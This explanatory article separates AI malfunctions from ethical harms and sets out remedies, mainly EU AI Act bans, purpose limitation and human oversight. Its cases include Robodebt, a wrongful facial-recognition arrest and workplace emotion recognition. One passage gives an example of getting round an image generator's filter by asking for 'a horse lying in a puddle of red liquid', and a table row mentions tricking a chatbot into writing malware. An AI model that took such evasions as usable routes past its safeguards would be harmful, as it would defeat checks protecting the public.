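# Interventions for ethical harms from AI: purpose limitation, application restriction and human oversight

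## Ethical harms and the three measures against them

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify suspects, sort job applications, score borrowers and rate staff. These systems can harm people by making errors, which engineers can often fix. They can also harm people when they work correctly, because the organisation should not have been doing the task at all or should not have left it to a machine. The main remedies for harms that do not depend on error are rules that forbid a use, rules that limit data or a system to a stated purpose, and arrangements for people to check and overrule the system's output.

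In 2023, police arrested a Florida man for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away at the time, but they had a facial recognition match between his photograph and an image of the suspect. The authorities later cleared him. In June 2026, he became a plaintiff in a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union against the local police department and others, CBS News reported in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

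A bank in Hungary used AI software to pick out keywords in recordings of its customer service calls and assess the speaker's emotional state, and it stored the results with each call. According to the law firm CMS, in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*, the bank used these results to prevent complaints and to rate the work of its call handlers. The national data protection authority fined it 250 million forints, about €676,000. Even if the software had never made a mistake, the bank would still have intruded on its employees by searching their voices for feelings and rating them on the results, and greater accuracy would, if anything, have made the intrusion worse.

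The Florida match was a malfunction, meaning that the system failed to do what its makers built it to do. It was supposed to find the man in the picture, but it found somebody else. The emotion reading, assuming it worked, was an ethical harm, which is a wrong done to people through an AI system's aim, use or way of deciding that would remain if the system made no errors. If neither system had made errors, the Florida arrest would not have happened, but nothing would have changed in the Hungarian call centre.

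One event can involve both kinds of harm. The Florida lawsuit alleges that police "let an error-prone artificial intelligence system stand in for an investigation", which is a complaint about the missing investigation as well as the error. Officers who stop investigating once they have a match do so whether or not the match is right. A better algorithm would have spared this man, but it would not make officers more willing to hear the next suspect's alibi.

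Ethical harms are also harder to notice. When a system wrongs people while working smoothly, there is no factual error to expose the harm, as there is with a wrongful arrest, and the people affected may not know the system exists. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Hungarian authority learned of the bank's emotion analysis only during another procedure. The bank had not clearly told callers about the analysis.

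The usual measures of quality also do not show whether an AI system should be used. The EU AI Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose as the use its supplier has in mind for it. Both definitions are in Article 3 of the marked-up text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system built to read emotions therefore has perfect performance if it reads them perfectly, whether or not anyone should be using it.

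### What each measure can reach

An application restriction forbids a use of AI or sets conditions on it. Purpose limitation means that data may be used only for stated purposes or compatible ones. Some proposals apply the same rule to models. Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it.

| Measure | What it acts on | Who can impose it | At what stage | What it cannot reach |
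|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application restriction | The use | Legislators; suppliers, by contract or licence; the using organisation, by internal policy | Before anyone buys or switches on the system | Uses that nobody thought to name; unfair handling of people within a permitted use |
| Purpose limitation | The purpose that the data or system serves | Legislators and data protection authorities; the organisation that states the purpose | On collecting data or adopting a system, and again at each proposed new use | A purpose that was wrong from the start |
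| Human oversight | The individual decision | Legislators; suppliers, through design; the using organisation, through staffing and authority | During operation, case by case | A wrong in the aim of the system itself |

The three measures would have worked differently in the call centre. An application restriction would have kept the bank from using the software on its staff at all. Parliament could have banned the practice, the software company could have refused to sell to employers for that purpose, or the bank's board could have ruled it out. Purpose limitation would have applied later, when the bank began analysing recordings of customer service calls for another purpose. Human oversight would have required a supervisor to review the software's score before it affected an employee's appraisal. That would help a call handler whose voice the software misread, or who had a good reason for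 sounding upset. But it would not stop the bank from monitoring employees' emotions, because even a conscientious supervisor would have to listen for someone's mood again to check the software's judgement.

Other ethical harms call for a different measure. If a hospital's records end up in a tool for screening job applicants, the hospital's original use was proper and screening applicants may be too, but moving the data from one use to the other is wrong. Purpose limitation addresses this harm. If a benefits office lets a system settle claims that no official ever considers, the aim may be legitimate and the data appropriate, but the claimant still lacks a person who will look at the case. Human oversight addresses that problem.

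Application restrictions have to be written in advance, so they can miss harmful uses that legislators did not foresee. When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, its list of bans did not mention "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators added them two years later, after such systems had come into widespread use, according to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Purpose limitation and human oversight require less exact foresight, because someone applies them to each new use or case as it arises. But they depend on the judgement of that person, who often works for the organisation that wants the use to go ahead.

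### Providers and deployers

Almost every rule on the subject refers to two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work. For example, a software company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot privately at home does not fall into either category.

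There is often a third party, the provider of a general-purpose model. Such a model can perform many different tasks, and developers build it into many different systems; the large language models of OpenAI and Google are examples. If the company that sells the ranking tool built it on another firm's model, one firm is the provider of the model and the other is the provider of the system, and neither meets the applicants.

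The provider sets an AI system's intended purpose, and under the EU AI Act its sales materials count towards that purpose, as do its instructions and technical documentation. The deployer decides which people the system will be applied to and what follows from its output. A rule that binds only one of them leaves the other's decisions unregulated, so the Act's bans generally cover both sale and use. For example, the European Commission's guidelines interpret "use" in the ban on reading emotions at work as binding employers too, from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

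### The structure of the EU AI Act

The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses and sets no specific duties for most of them, because they pose little or no risk. Its provisions relevant to ethical harms fall into four groups.

- **Prohibited practices.** Article 5 bans certain uses outright, among them social scoring and the inference of emotions at work and in education, subject to exceptions. The amended article has ten lettered bans. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page, counts nine, because it merges the two that legislators added in 2026.
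- **High-risk systems.** The Act permits these subject to special duties, human oversight among them. A system can be high-risk because its use appears in a list, Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU law already regulates, or is itself such a product, as with some medical devices.
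- **Transparency duties.** Article 50 requires openness about certain systems, such as those that talk to people, generate images or text, or score emotions. As the law firm Goodwin notes in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), these duties hold whether or not the system is high-risk.
- **General-purpose models.** A separate chapter places duties on the providers of these models, which have no single use by which to classify them.

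A single telephone call can fall into several of these groups at once, because the rules on emotion recognition depend on whose emotions the company infers and where. Using software to infer a call handler's emotions from their voice is prohibited. The ban does not apply if the same software analyses only the customer's voice, and CMS reports in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* that the Commission uses this example to draw the distinction. The company must still tell callers about the software under the transparency duties, and emotion recognition also appears among the high-risk uses.

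A system that meets the high-risk duties can still wrong people. The preamble to the 2026 amendments lists the risks that the requirements address: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Most of these are ways for a system to fail at its task. A provider could address all of them and still sell a tool for a task that nobody should carry out, so the Act also needs a list of bans.

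The Act applies to providers outside the EU that sell AI systems in the EU, and to non-EU providers and deployers when someone uses their system's output there. It does not apply to the Florida police. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed and used solely for scientific research.

### When the rules start

The duties take effect in stages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved several of the dates. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and, for the last row, from the amending regulation.

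| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; definitions; measures on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the bans and of the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
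| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

All the bans are now in force. The latest ones took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The duty of human oversight is not yet in force. It was due in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but the business federation FEDIL lists it among the postponed obligations.

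Legislators named missing technical standards and late preparations by national authorities among the main reasons for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement, so without standards each provider must work out for itself what will satisfy a regulator. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest.

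Many systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after the new dates. A system already on the market by the relevant date will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a provider who lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 may keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030. The bans apply to systems regardless of when they went on the market.

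Data protection law already applies to both old and new systems. Article 2 of the Act leaves in place the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and the Hungarian authority relied on the GDPR alone when it fined the bank. It found that the bank had breached several provisions, including those on purpose limitation, on telling people what happens to their data and on their right to object. It also ordered the bank to comply. Employees may have further protection, because the Act allows member states to keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that favour workers more than its own rules do. It also allows collective agreements that do this.

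## Sorting wrongs from malfunctions

Anyone handling a complaint about an AI system has to work out what went wrong before choosing a remedy. More testing will not help if the organisation should not be doing the task at all, and banning the task is rarely the right response to a fault an engineer could repair. Four questions help distinguish these situations.

1. Did the system do what its makers built it to do? If it did not, there is a malfunction, and somebody has to repair the system, retest it or stop using it. The remaining questions still apply, because a system that fails can wrong people as well.
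2. Would an error-free version still wrong people? Imagine that every output is correct and that everything else stays the same, including the task, the data, the letters and the staff. Any grounds for complaint that remain point to an ethical harm.
3. Does the wrong lie in the aim, in a new use, or in the treatment of the individual? A wrongful aim calls for an application restriction. If the aim is acceptable but the organisation has taken the data or the system from some other purpose, the remedy is purpose limitation. If nobody considers the person's case or listens to their objections, the remedy is human oversight, usually together with a duty to give reasons.
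4. Who could have prevented it? The answer shows whom the measure should bind, which may be the provider, the deployer, a legislator or several of them.

"Correct" in the second question has to mean correct about what the organisation wants to know. Software can follow its specification and still get this wrong, as an Australian case shows.

### Robodebt

From 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were overpaid social security benefits. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that it "was not technically an AI system", but the four questions apply to any automated decision. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax office data and spread it evenly over the year. It compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits, and treated the difference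 as an overpayment.

Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stopped work and claimed benefits until June, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging the A$26,000 they earned over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight of the claim and calculates a debt. A former student whose account appears in Austaxpolicy had almost exactly this experience after six months of full-time work and six months on a student payment. The problem was predictable, since about 53% of Australian casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

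By late 2016 the Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, bringing the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

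The system did the calculation correctly, and an engineer who checked the code against the specification might have found nothing to repair. But the government wanted to find overpayments, and for that purpose the scheme malfunctioned on a huge scale, because an average cannot show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight.

If the department had used real fortnightly earnings and got every debt right, most of the injustice would disappear, because asking people to repay money they were not entitled to is a legitimate aim. Some would remain, however. The letters did not explain the basis of the debts, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*, so recipients could not assess whether a debt was right or easily challenge it. Even a genuine overpayment does not prove that the recipient broke a rule, but officials seem to have assumed that anyone with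 an averaged debt must have failed to report income, which opened the way to a penalty. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called this "an extraordinary assumption", in a passage reproduced on the website of Self-Employed Australia.

These remaining wrongs concern the treatment of individuals, so they point to human oversight and a duty to give reasons. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to a review and a plain explanation of the process. It also recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The lawyer quoted in IDM took the report's key message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop", but that person would also have needed payslips to check the averaged figure against and the authority to drop the debt.

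The scheme also raises a question about purpose, because it used tax office data to police benefits. The Commission recommended seeking legal advice on whether the whole data exchange was lawful.

The government was responsible for both the design and the use of the scheme, so no outside supplier could have prevented the harm by refusing the job. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. Lawyers, the administrative tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner might all have stopped it but, in the words of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, "did not or could not". Several of the Commission's recommendations therefore apply before a scheme starts. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on that point go to ministers with the proposal.

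### A fake nude and a false match

An app that turns an ordinary photograph of a woman into a fake nude is easier to classify as a wrong, because it does what its makers built it to do. Fixing its errors would make things worse for her, since the picture would be more convincing. The aim itself is wrong, so the appropriate measure is an application restriction, and EU law now bans such apps. Human oversight would not help, because the only person who could review the picture is the one who asked for it.

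The last question is hard to answer because a general image generator can produce the same picture. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) sorted a random sample of 200 incidents by cause. In 48 of them, she could not tell whether a developer had built a system for harm or a user had misused an ordinary one. The remedy depends on which it was. A legislator can ban an app that exists only to undress people, but a general image generator has many proper uses, so its provider has to forbid this use and try to block it. Safeguards that stop harmful requests may also stop harmless ones.

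A wrongful arrest after a false face match, like the one in Florida, is both a malfunction and a wrong. Even a correct match shows only that the suspect is the person in the picture, not that this person committed a crime, so the police still owe the suspect an investigation. Better testing and better images address the malfunction, but addressing the wrong requires a condition on use, such that officers must have independent evidence before they make an arrest, and somebody with the authority to enforce it.

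Both the provider and the police can prevent such arrests, as two examples in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) show. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition service at its default setting on members of the US Congress, the service falsely matched 28 of them with people in a mugshot database. Amazon replied that police should demand a confidence score of at least 95%. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it did not know it had to change the default. In Las Vegas, the police were at fault. In a single year, they ran almost half of their searches on images that their own records classed as "non-suitable".

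### Responsibilities between people

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) offer a philosophical account that helps identify who could have prevented a harm. They define ethical risk for AI as the possibility that one stakeholder will fail in an ethical responsibility towards another. A stakeholder is anyone who affects the system or is affected by its use. They also assume that machines have no moral agency, so the responsibilities always belong to people and organisations.

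A harm sets back someone's interests, whereas a wrong breaches a duty owed to them, and either can occur without the other. A reckless driver who hits nobody has done wrong without causing harm. On this view, an organisation can wrong people by exposing them to a risk it had no right to impose, even if no harm results.

To determine who owes what to whom, the authors ask three things about each risk: who decides on it, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. If these are different people, those exposed depend on whoever decides. This dependence is not always objectionable, but it becomes domination when the decision-maker's power is arbitrary, meaning that no effective rules or procedures limit it. In one of their examples, a trial of self-driving taxis, the passengers have chosen to ride and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers have made no such choice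 and cannot keep the cars off their roads, so the company dominates them unless the law or its own obligations restrain it.

In Robodebt, the government made the decisions and stood to gain, while benefit recipients bore the risk. Douglas and colleagues warn that decision-makers in this position are more willing to take risks. A right of appeal would have limited the government's power, but only if recipients had known enough to use it.

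However, the account does not separate wrongs from malfunctions. A developer who neglects to test a self-driving car also fails in a responsibility to pedestrians, so a crash caused by a software fault can fall within the definition. The account also leaves the specific responsibilities to be worked out for each system from professional duties, laws and general ethics. Its main value is that it directs attention to everyone who made a decision about the system, including people who never worked on it directly.

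### How harm comes about

Hoffmann's approach is more empirical. She studied more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, and identified six ways AI leads to harm. She then checked these categories against the random sample of 200. The third column below relates the categories to the distinction between malfunction and ethical harm, and the last gives remedies Hoffmann discusses.

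| Mechanism | Example | Malfunction or ethical harm? | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nudes | Ethical harm, in the aim | Prohibition, where the harm is unacceptable |
| Misuse | Cloned celebrity voices used for hate speech | Usually ethical harm, in the user's aim | Restricted access; controls on outputs |
| Attacks on the system | Tricking a chatbot into writing malware | Malfunction that an outsider provokes | Security; backup checks |
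| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm that wrongly cut disabled people's care hours | Malfunction | Testing; complaints and redress |
| Failure of human oversight | UK visas cancelled after a flawed voice check | Often both | Better interfaces and working conditions for reviewers |
| Integration harm | Software that gave Starbucks staff erratic shifts | Usually ethical harm | Assessing the impact before adoption |

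Integration harm, the least familiar of these, arises when a working system is used in an unsuitable setting, even though nobody intends it to be harmful. Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to predicted customer numbers. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Better predictions would not have solved this, because the company had designed the tool around its own costs and left out its employees' need for a steady income.

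AI failures were the most common mechanism, occurring in 89 of the 200 incidents. This count doesn't establish that malfunctions are more common than wrongs overall, because the database depends on what journalists choose to cover. Hoffmann thinks the database probably under-represents integration harms, which are less spectacular. An incident can also involve several mechanisms.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with the capabilities of the model. She did not calculate a correlation, but drew this conclusion from the many cases in which simple, single-purpose systems did serious damage. These cases show that a weak system can be dangerous, and Robodebt, which needed nothing more advanced than division, is an even clearer example. Estimating how much the risk rises with capability would require knowing how many systems of each kind were in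 use without causing harm. In practice, a rule that covers only the most powerful models will miss many ethical harms, whereas a rule about uses can catch them however simple the software is.

### The objection that many systems do not work

Raji and colleagues argue that critics, scholars and legislators who discuss the ethics of AI tend to assume that the systems work, and so accept the claims of the companies selling them. For example, someone who objects that software lets an employer read workers' feelings has assumed that it can read them. Auditors of hiring tools show the same habit, since they mostly compare selection rates between groups and rarely check whether the tool can identify a good employee.

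To show how often the assumption fails, the authors collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology reportedly caused harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- tasks that no system could perform, such as detecting criminality from a face;
- faults in design or engineering;
- breakdowns after release, for instance when conditions change;
- false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

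The authors think it is much simpler to act against a product that does not work, because it has no place on the market. Acting against one that works requires weighing its benefits against its harms, and people may disagree about both. Existing law can also often deal with products that do not work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone.

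This is a good reason to ask first whether the system works, and to ask for evidence, but the other questions are still necessary. The 283 cases cannot show what proportion of AI systems fail, because they were chosen because they failed, and they all predate the release of ChatGPT. An objection based only on poor performance also no longer applies once performance improves. If the only complaint against the Hungarian bank had been that its software misread voices, the bank could have answered it by buying better software.

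The two diagnoses therefore call for different remedies, and often both apply. Idaho used an algorithm to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When some reported sudden, drastic cuts and civil liberties lawyers asked for the formula, the state said it was a trade secret. A court later ordered the state to disclose it, revealing that the developers had thrown out two-thirds of the records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. Better data would have fixed the malfunction, but it would not have explained to anyone why their support was cut, and people are owed a reason even when the calculation is right.

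Raji and colleagues do not deny this. They say that functionality is a concern that "often precedes" other ethical problems, and they admit that arguments about impossible tasks sometimes depend on morally contested premises. The claim that no software can read emotions from a face, for example, depends partly on what emotions are. Someone who wants to stop the practice has a stronger case arguing both that it doesn't work and that it is wrong than arguing either alone.

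### What companies tell their investors

Companies seem much more willing to acknowledge that their AI systems may fail than that working systems may harm the public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, with documents that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In these filings, companies must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

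For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. The researchers used language models to label each incident and each relevant passage with one of 24 types of risk, and checked samples against a human coder. They then looked for passages that matched each incident's type of risk. For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk beforehand or in its next filing. The researchers found a disclosure of the relevant risk for 67% of what they call "system failures", compared with 2% of "social system harms".

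The gap also appears within a single firm. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures and for none of its social system harms. The size of the gap depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. When they used seven broad domains instead of 24 types, the share of social system harms whose risk companies never disclosed fell from 98% to 58%, compared with 33% for system failures. Even a match may mean little, since Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk when its chatbot made things up.

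The categories behind the two percentages do not match the distinction between malfunctions and ethical harms. "System failures" covers unreliable performance, false information and security weaknesses, which is fairly close to malfunction. "Social system harms" covers disinformation and surveillance, damage to the information ecosystem and the concentration of power. These harms fall on society at large, whereas many ethical harms fall on identifiable people, such as a call handler whose employer analyses her voice.

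Discrimination and privacy violations probably include many ethical harms. They belong to neither group, and filings covered fewer than half of them. Even these types mix wrongs with malfunctions. The researchers classed one study of emotion recognition software as discrimination because the software read black faces as angrier than white ones. Correcting that error would not settle whether anyone should use the software.

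Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it. People can sue over discrimination or a breach of privacy, but hardly anyone has a claim over damage to public debate. This would explain the pattern, although the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. If they are right, fining companies for ethical harms would also make them more likely to report those harms. Many cases would still be missing, since 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the commission. Deliberate misuse made up 43% of all incidents but only 8% of those the researchers could match, largely because the records often don't name the organisation behind the system.

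## Prohibiting a use by law

A legislator who objects to a use of AI can ban it, or allow it on conditions such as prior testing, human review or a court's permission. A ban leaves less to the judgement of the organisation that wants to use the system than conditions do. But it also stops everyone who would have used the system well, so the legislator needs a way to compare the harm and the benefit it would prevent.

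### Weighing misuse against use

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes testing restrictions on AI by multiplying two ratios. The test is based on the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", the idea that almost any attempt to stop bad uses also gets in the way of good ones.

- The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from proper use. Each total is the number of cases multiplied by the average harm or benefit per case.
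- The targetedness ratio is the share of the harm that a restriction removes, divided by the share of the benefit that it removes. It is high when the restriction catches most misuses and few proper uses. (The authors' definition in words has this ratio upside down, but their formula and the rest of their argument use it this way round.)

Multiplying the two gives the ratio of harm prevented to benefit lost. If the ratio is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage, before counting the cost of running it.

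For example, suppose a general image generator makes a million harmless pictures, each with a benefit of 1, and 1,000 fake nudes, each with a harm of 50. A specialised app makes another 1,000 fake nudes and only 100 harmless pictures.

| Restriction | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the general generator that stops 80% of fake nudes and 1% of harmless pictures | 40,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
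| Ban on the general generator | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 |
| Ban on the specialised app | 50,000 | 100 | 500 |

A complete ban removes all the harm and all the benefit, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and whether it is justified depends on the value ratio. A ban therefore suits an app with a single bad purpose. Anderljung and Hazell's example is DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs. If a restriction makes such a system worthless, they write, that is "a blessing, not a curse". A legislator can get a similar result for a technology with many uses by defining the banned use so narrowly that almost everything it covers is misuse.

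Real filters have been less precise than the one in the table. When the authors were writing, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, yet a user could get a violent picture from such a system by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. The authors generally prefer later measures, such as removing harmful pictures from a platform or punishing whoever made them, because by then more is known about what the person did. They favour restricting the technology itself when those measures are too weak, the harm is large and a well-aimed restriction is available.

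The test can help to choose a remedy for an ethical harm, but it cannot determine whether a use is harmful. It deals with misuse, defined as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and is deliberately limited to cases that most people would recognise as harmful. The Hungarian bank that analysed its call handlers' voices wanted fewer complaints and better service. Someone applying the test would first have to decide that reading employees' emotions is a harm and then put a number on it, while the bank would count every calmer call as a benefit.

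### Banning systems that work

The preamble to the EU AI Act gives two reasons for banning emotion inference at work: the software is unreliable, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and it intrudes on people who are in a weak position to object. According to *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, the practice threatens privacy, dignity and freedom of thought, especially where an employer or a school holds power over the person.

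Better software would resolve only the complaint about reliability. Accuracy would not justify the databases that companies build by collecting photographs of faces from across the internet, because more accurate matching makes it harder for anyone to remain anonymous. In these cases, a condition such as an accuracy test would give approval to a wrongful practice, and a requirement to weigh the interests case by case would usually leave the decision to the organisation that benefits.

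EU legislators adopted this view on emotion recognition gradually. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not ban the practice at work, and the European Parliament added a ban in its 2023 amendments, according to Wolters Kluwer.

The main argument against bans is that they rule out benefits along with harms. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) describes an employer that wants to use software to assess job candidates' expressions and voices, hoping to reduce interviewer bias. The Act's ban applies even if the software would reduce bias. People may also move to an organisation or method that the ban does not cover, such as using software to look for anger in the transcript of a call instead of the recording.

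Definitions can also become outdated. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, warns the firms it advises that the Commission's guidelines on the bans, published in February 2025, do not cover the two bans that legislators added in 2026. Writing more precise rules is only a partial solution because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out, people can then barely comply while doing much the same thing.

These objections are stronger against bans on a whole technology than against a ban on one use in one setting, such as employers using AI to read their staff's emotions. In that case, the lost benefits are small and staff have few other ways to protect themselves.

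### The ten prohibited practices

Article 5 mostly takes this narrower approach. The table summarises the amended text published by Osborne Clarke.

| Point | Act | Threshold | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating people by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Seriously impairs an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm | None listed |
| (b) | Exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Materially distorts behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm | None listed |
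| (ba) | Generating or altering realistic intimate material of an identifiable person | No explicit consent; separate tests for providers and deployers | Edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown |
| (bb) | Generating or altering child sexual abuse material | The same separate tests | Cases where national law provides a "without right" defence |
| (c) | Scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics | Leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate | None listed |
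| (d) | Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime |
| (e) | Building or expanding face recognition databases | Untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None listed |
| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | No further threshold | Medical or safety reasons |
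| (g) | Sorting individuals by their biometric data | Aims to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or belief, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; some police work |
| (h) | Live face recognition, or other remote biometric identification, by police in public places | Not strictly necessary for one of three listed aims | The three aims, with safeguards |

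An authority has to establish every element of a ban, so each extra condition makes the ban narrower. Only the bans on manipulation and exploitation require significant harm. An authority can enforce the ban on emotion inference without showing that any employee was harmed, which suits a rule against a practice that is wrong in itself.

The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status probably breaks the ban. A judge who consults a risk assessment tool when deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial does not, because the decision also rests on the legal grounds for detention. The Commission says any other elements must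 be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that organisations cannot evade the ban by adding a token fact.

The ban on crime prediction does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. It also excludes most predictions that a private company makes to protect its own finances. A tax office that looks for irregularities instead of crimes may therefore fall outside it, although the ban on social scoring could still apply.

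### Emotions at work

In its guidelines on the ban on emotion inference, the Commission interprets "emotion" and "workplace" broadly. But it limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or gait. Software that infers an employee's anger from the words of an email is outside the ban, even if it reaches the same conclusion as software that analyses their voice.

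*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, describes some uncertainties about the ban on emotion recognition. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers both emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions, so it is unclear whether an employer may use video calls to detect who intends to resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. It is also unclear how the ban applies to a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a tool for transcribing meetings.

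Suppose a call centre wants software that scores both speakers on every call by their tone of voice. Team leaders would see the scores and use them in staff appraisals. The call centre can work through the guidelines as follows.

1. Is anyone supplying or using an AI system? The call centre is a deployer, and the ban on "use" covers employers. The software company is a provider, and it may not sell the system for this purpose either.
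2. Does the system infer emotions from biometric data? Tone of voice is biometric data, and a score for anger, impatience or irritation is an inference about emotion. Calling it a score for "attitude" would make no difference, because the Commission treats the two as equivalent. If the software only detected that somebody had raised their voice, and nobody used this to infer a feeling, it would fall outside the ban.
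3. Are these people at work? The staff are, including those who take calls at home. The ban also protects job applicants and staff on probation. The customers are not at work, so scoring their voices is not a prohibited practice.
4. Does an exception apply? The call centre might argue that it wants to protect its staff from stress. But the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress and burnout from the medical exception, and the safety exception protects only life and health. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *EU AI Act Explainer* (2025) adds that an employer relying on either exception must show an explicit need, do no more than is strictly necessary and have sufficient safeguards.

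The call centre must therefore stop scoring its staff. It may score customers if it tells them, and from December 2027 it will also have to meet the high-risk duties. The guidelines require safeguards to keep the software from tracking employees at the same time. For instance, the call centre could record the two speakers on separate channels and analyse only the customer's channel.

The guidelines allow one exception. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that a call centre may use such tools on staff for personal training if it does not share the data with those responsible for human resources. In this example, the team leaders who would coach the staff also write their appraisals, so the call centre would have to keep the results from them. It would still be taking a risk, because the Act itself contains no such exception, as Technology's Legal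 Edge notes. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively, as the European Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

A manager could also get around the ban by ranking call handlers by how angry their customers sounded, and no safeguard on the staff channel would stop this. The ban would probably not apply, because the ranking would not infer the employees' own emotions, although data protection law still would. The ranking might put much the same pressure on staff as monitoring their emotions directly.

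### Live face recognition by police

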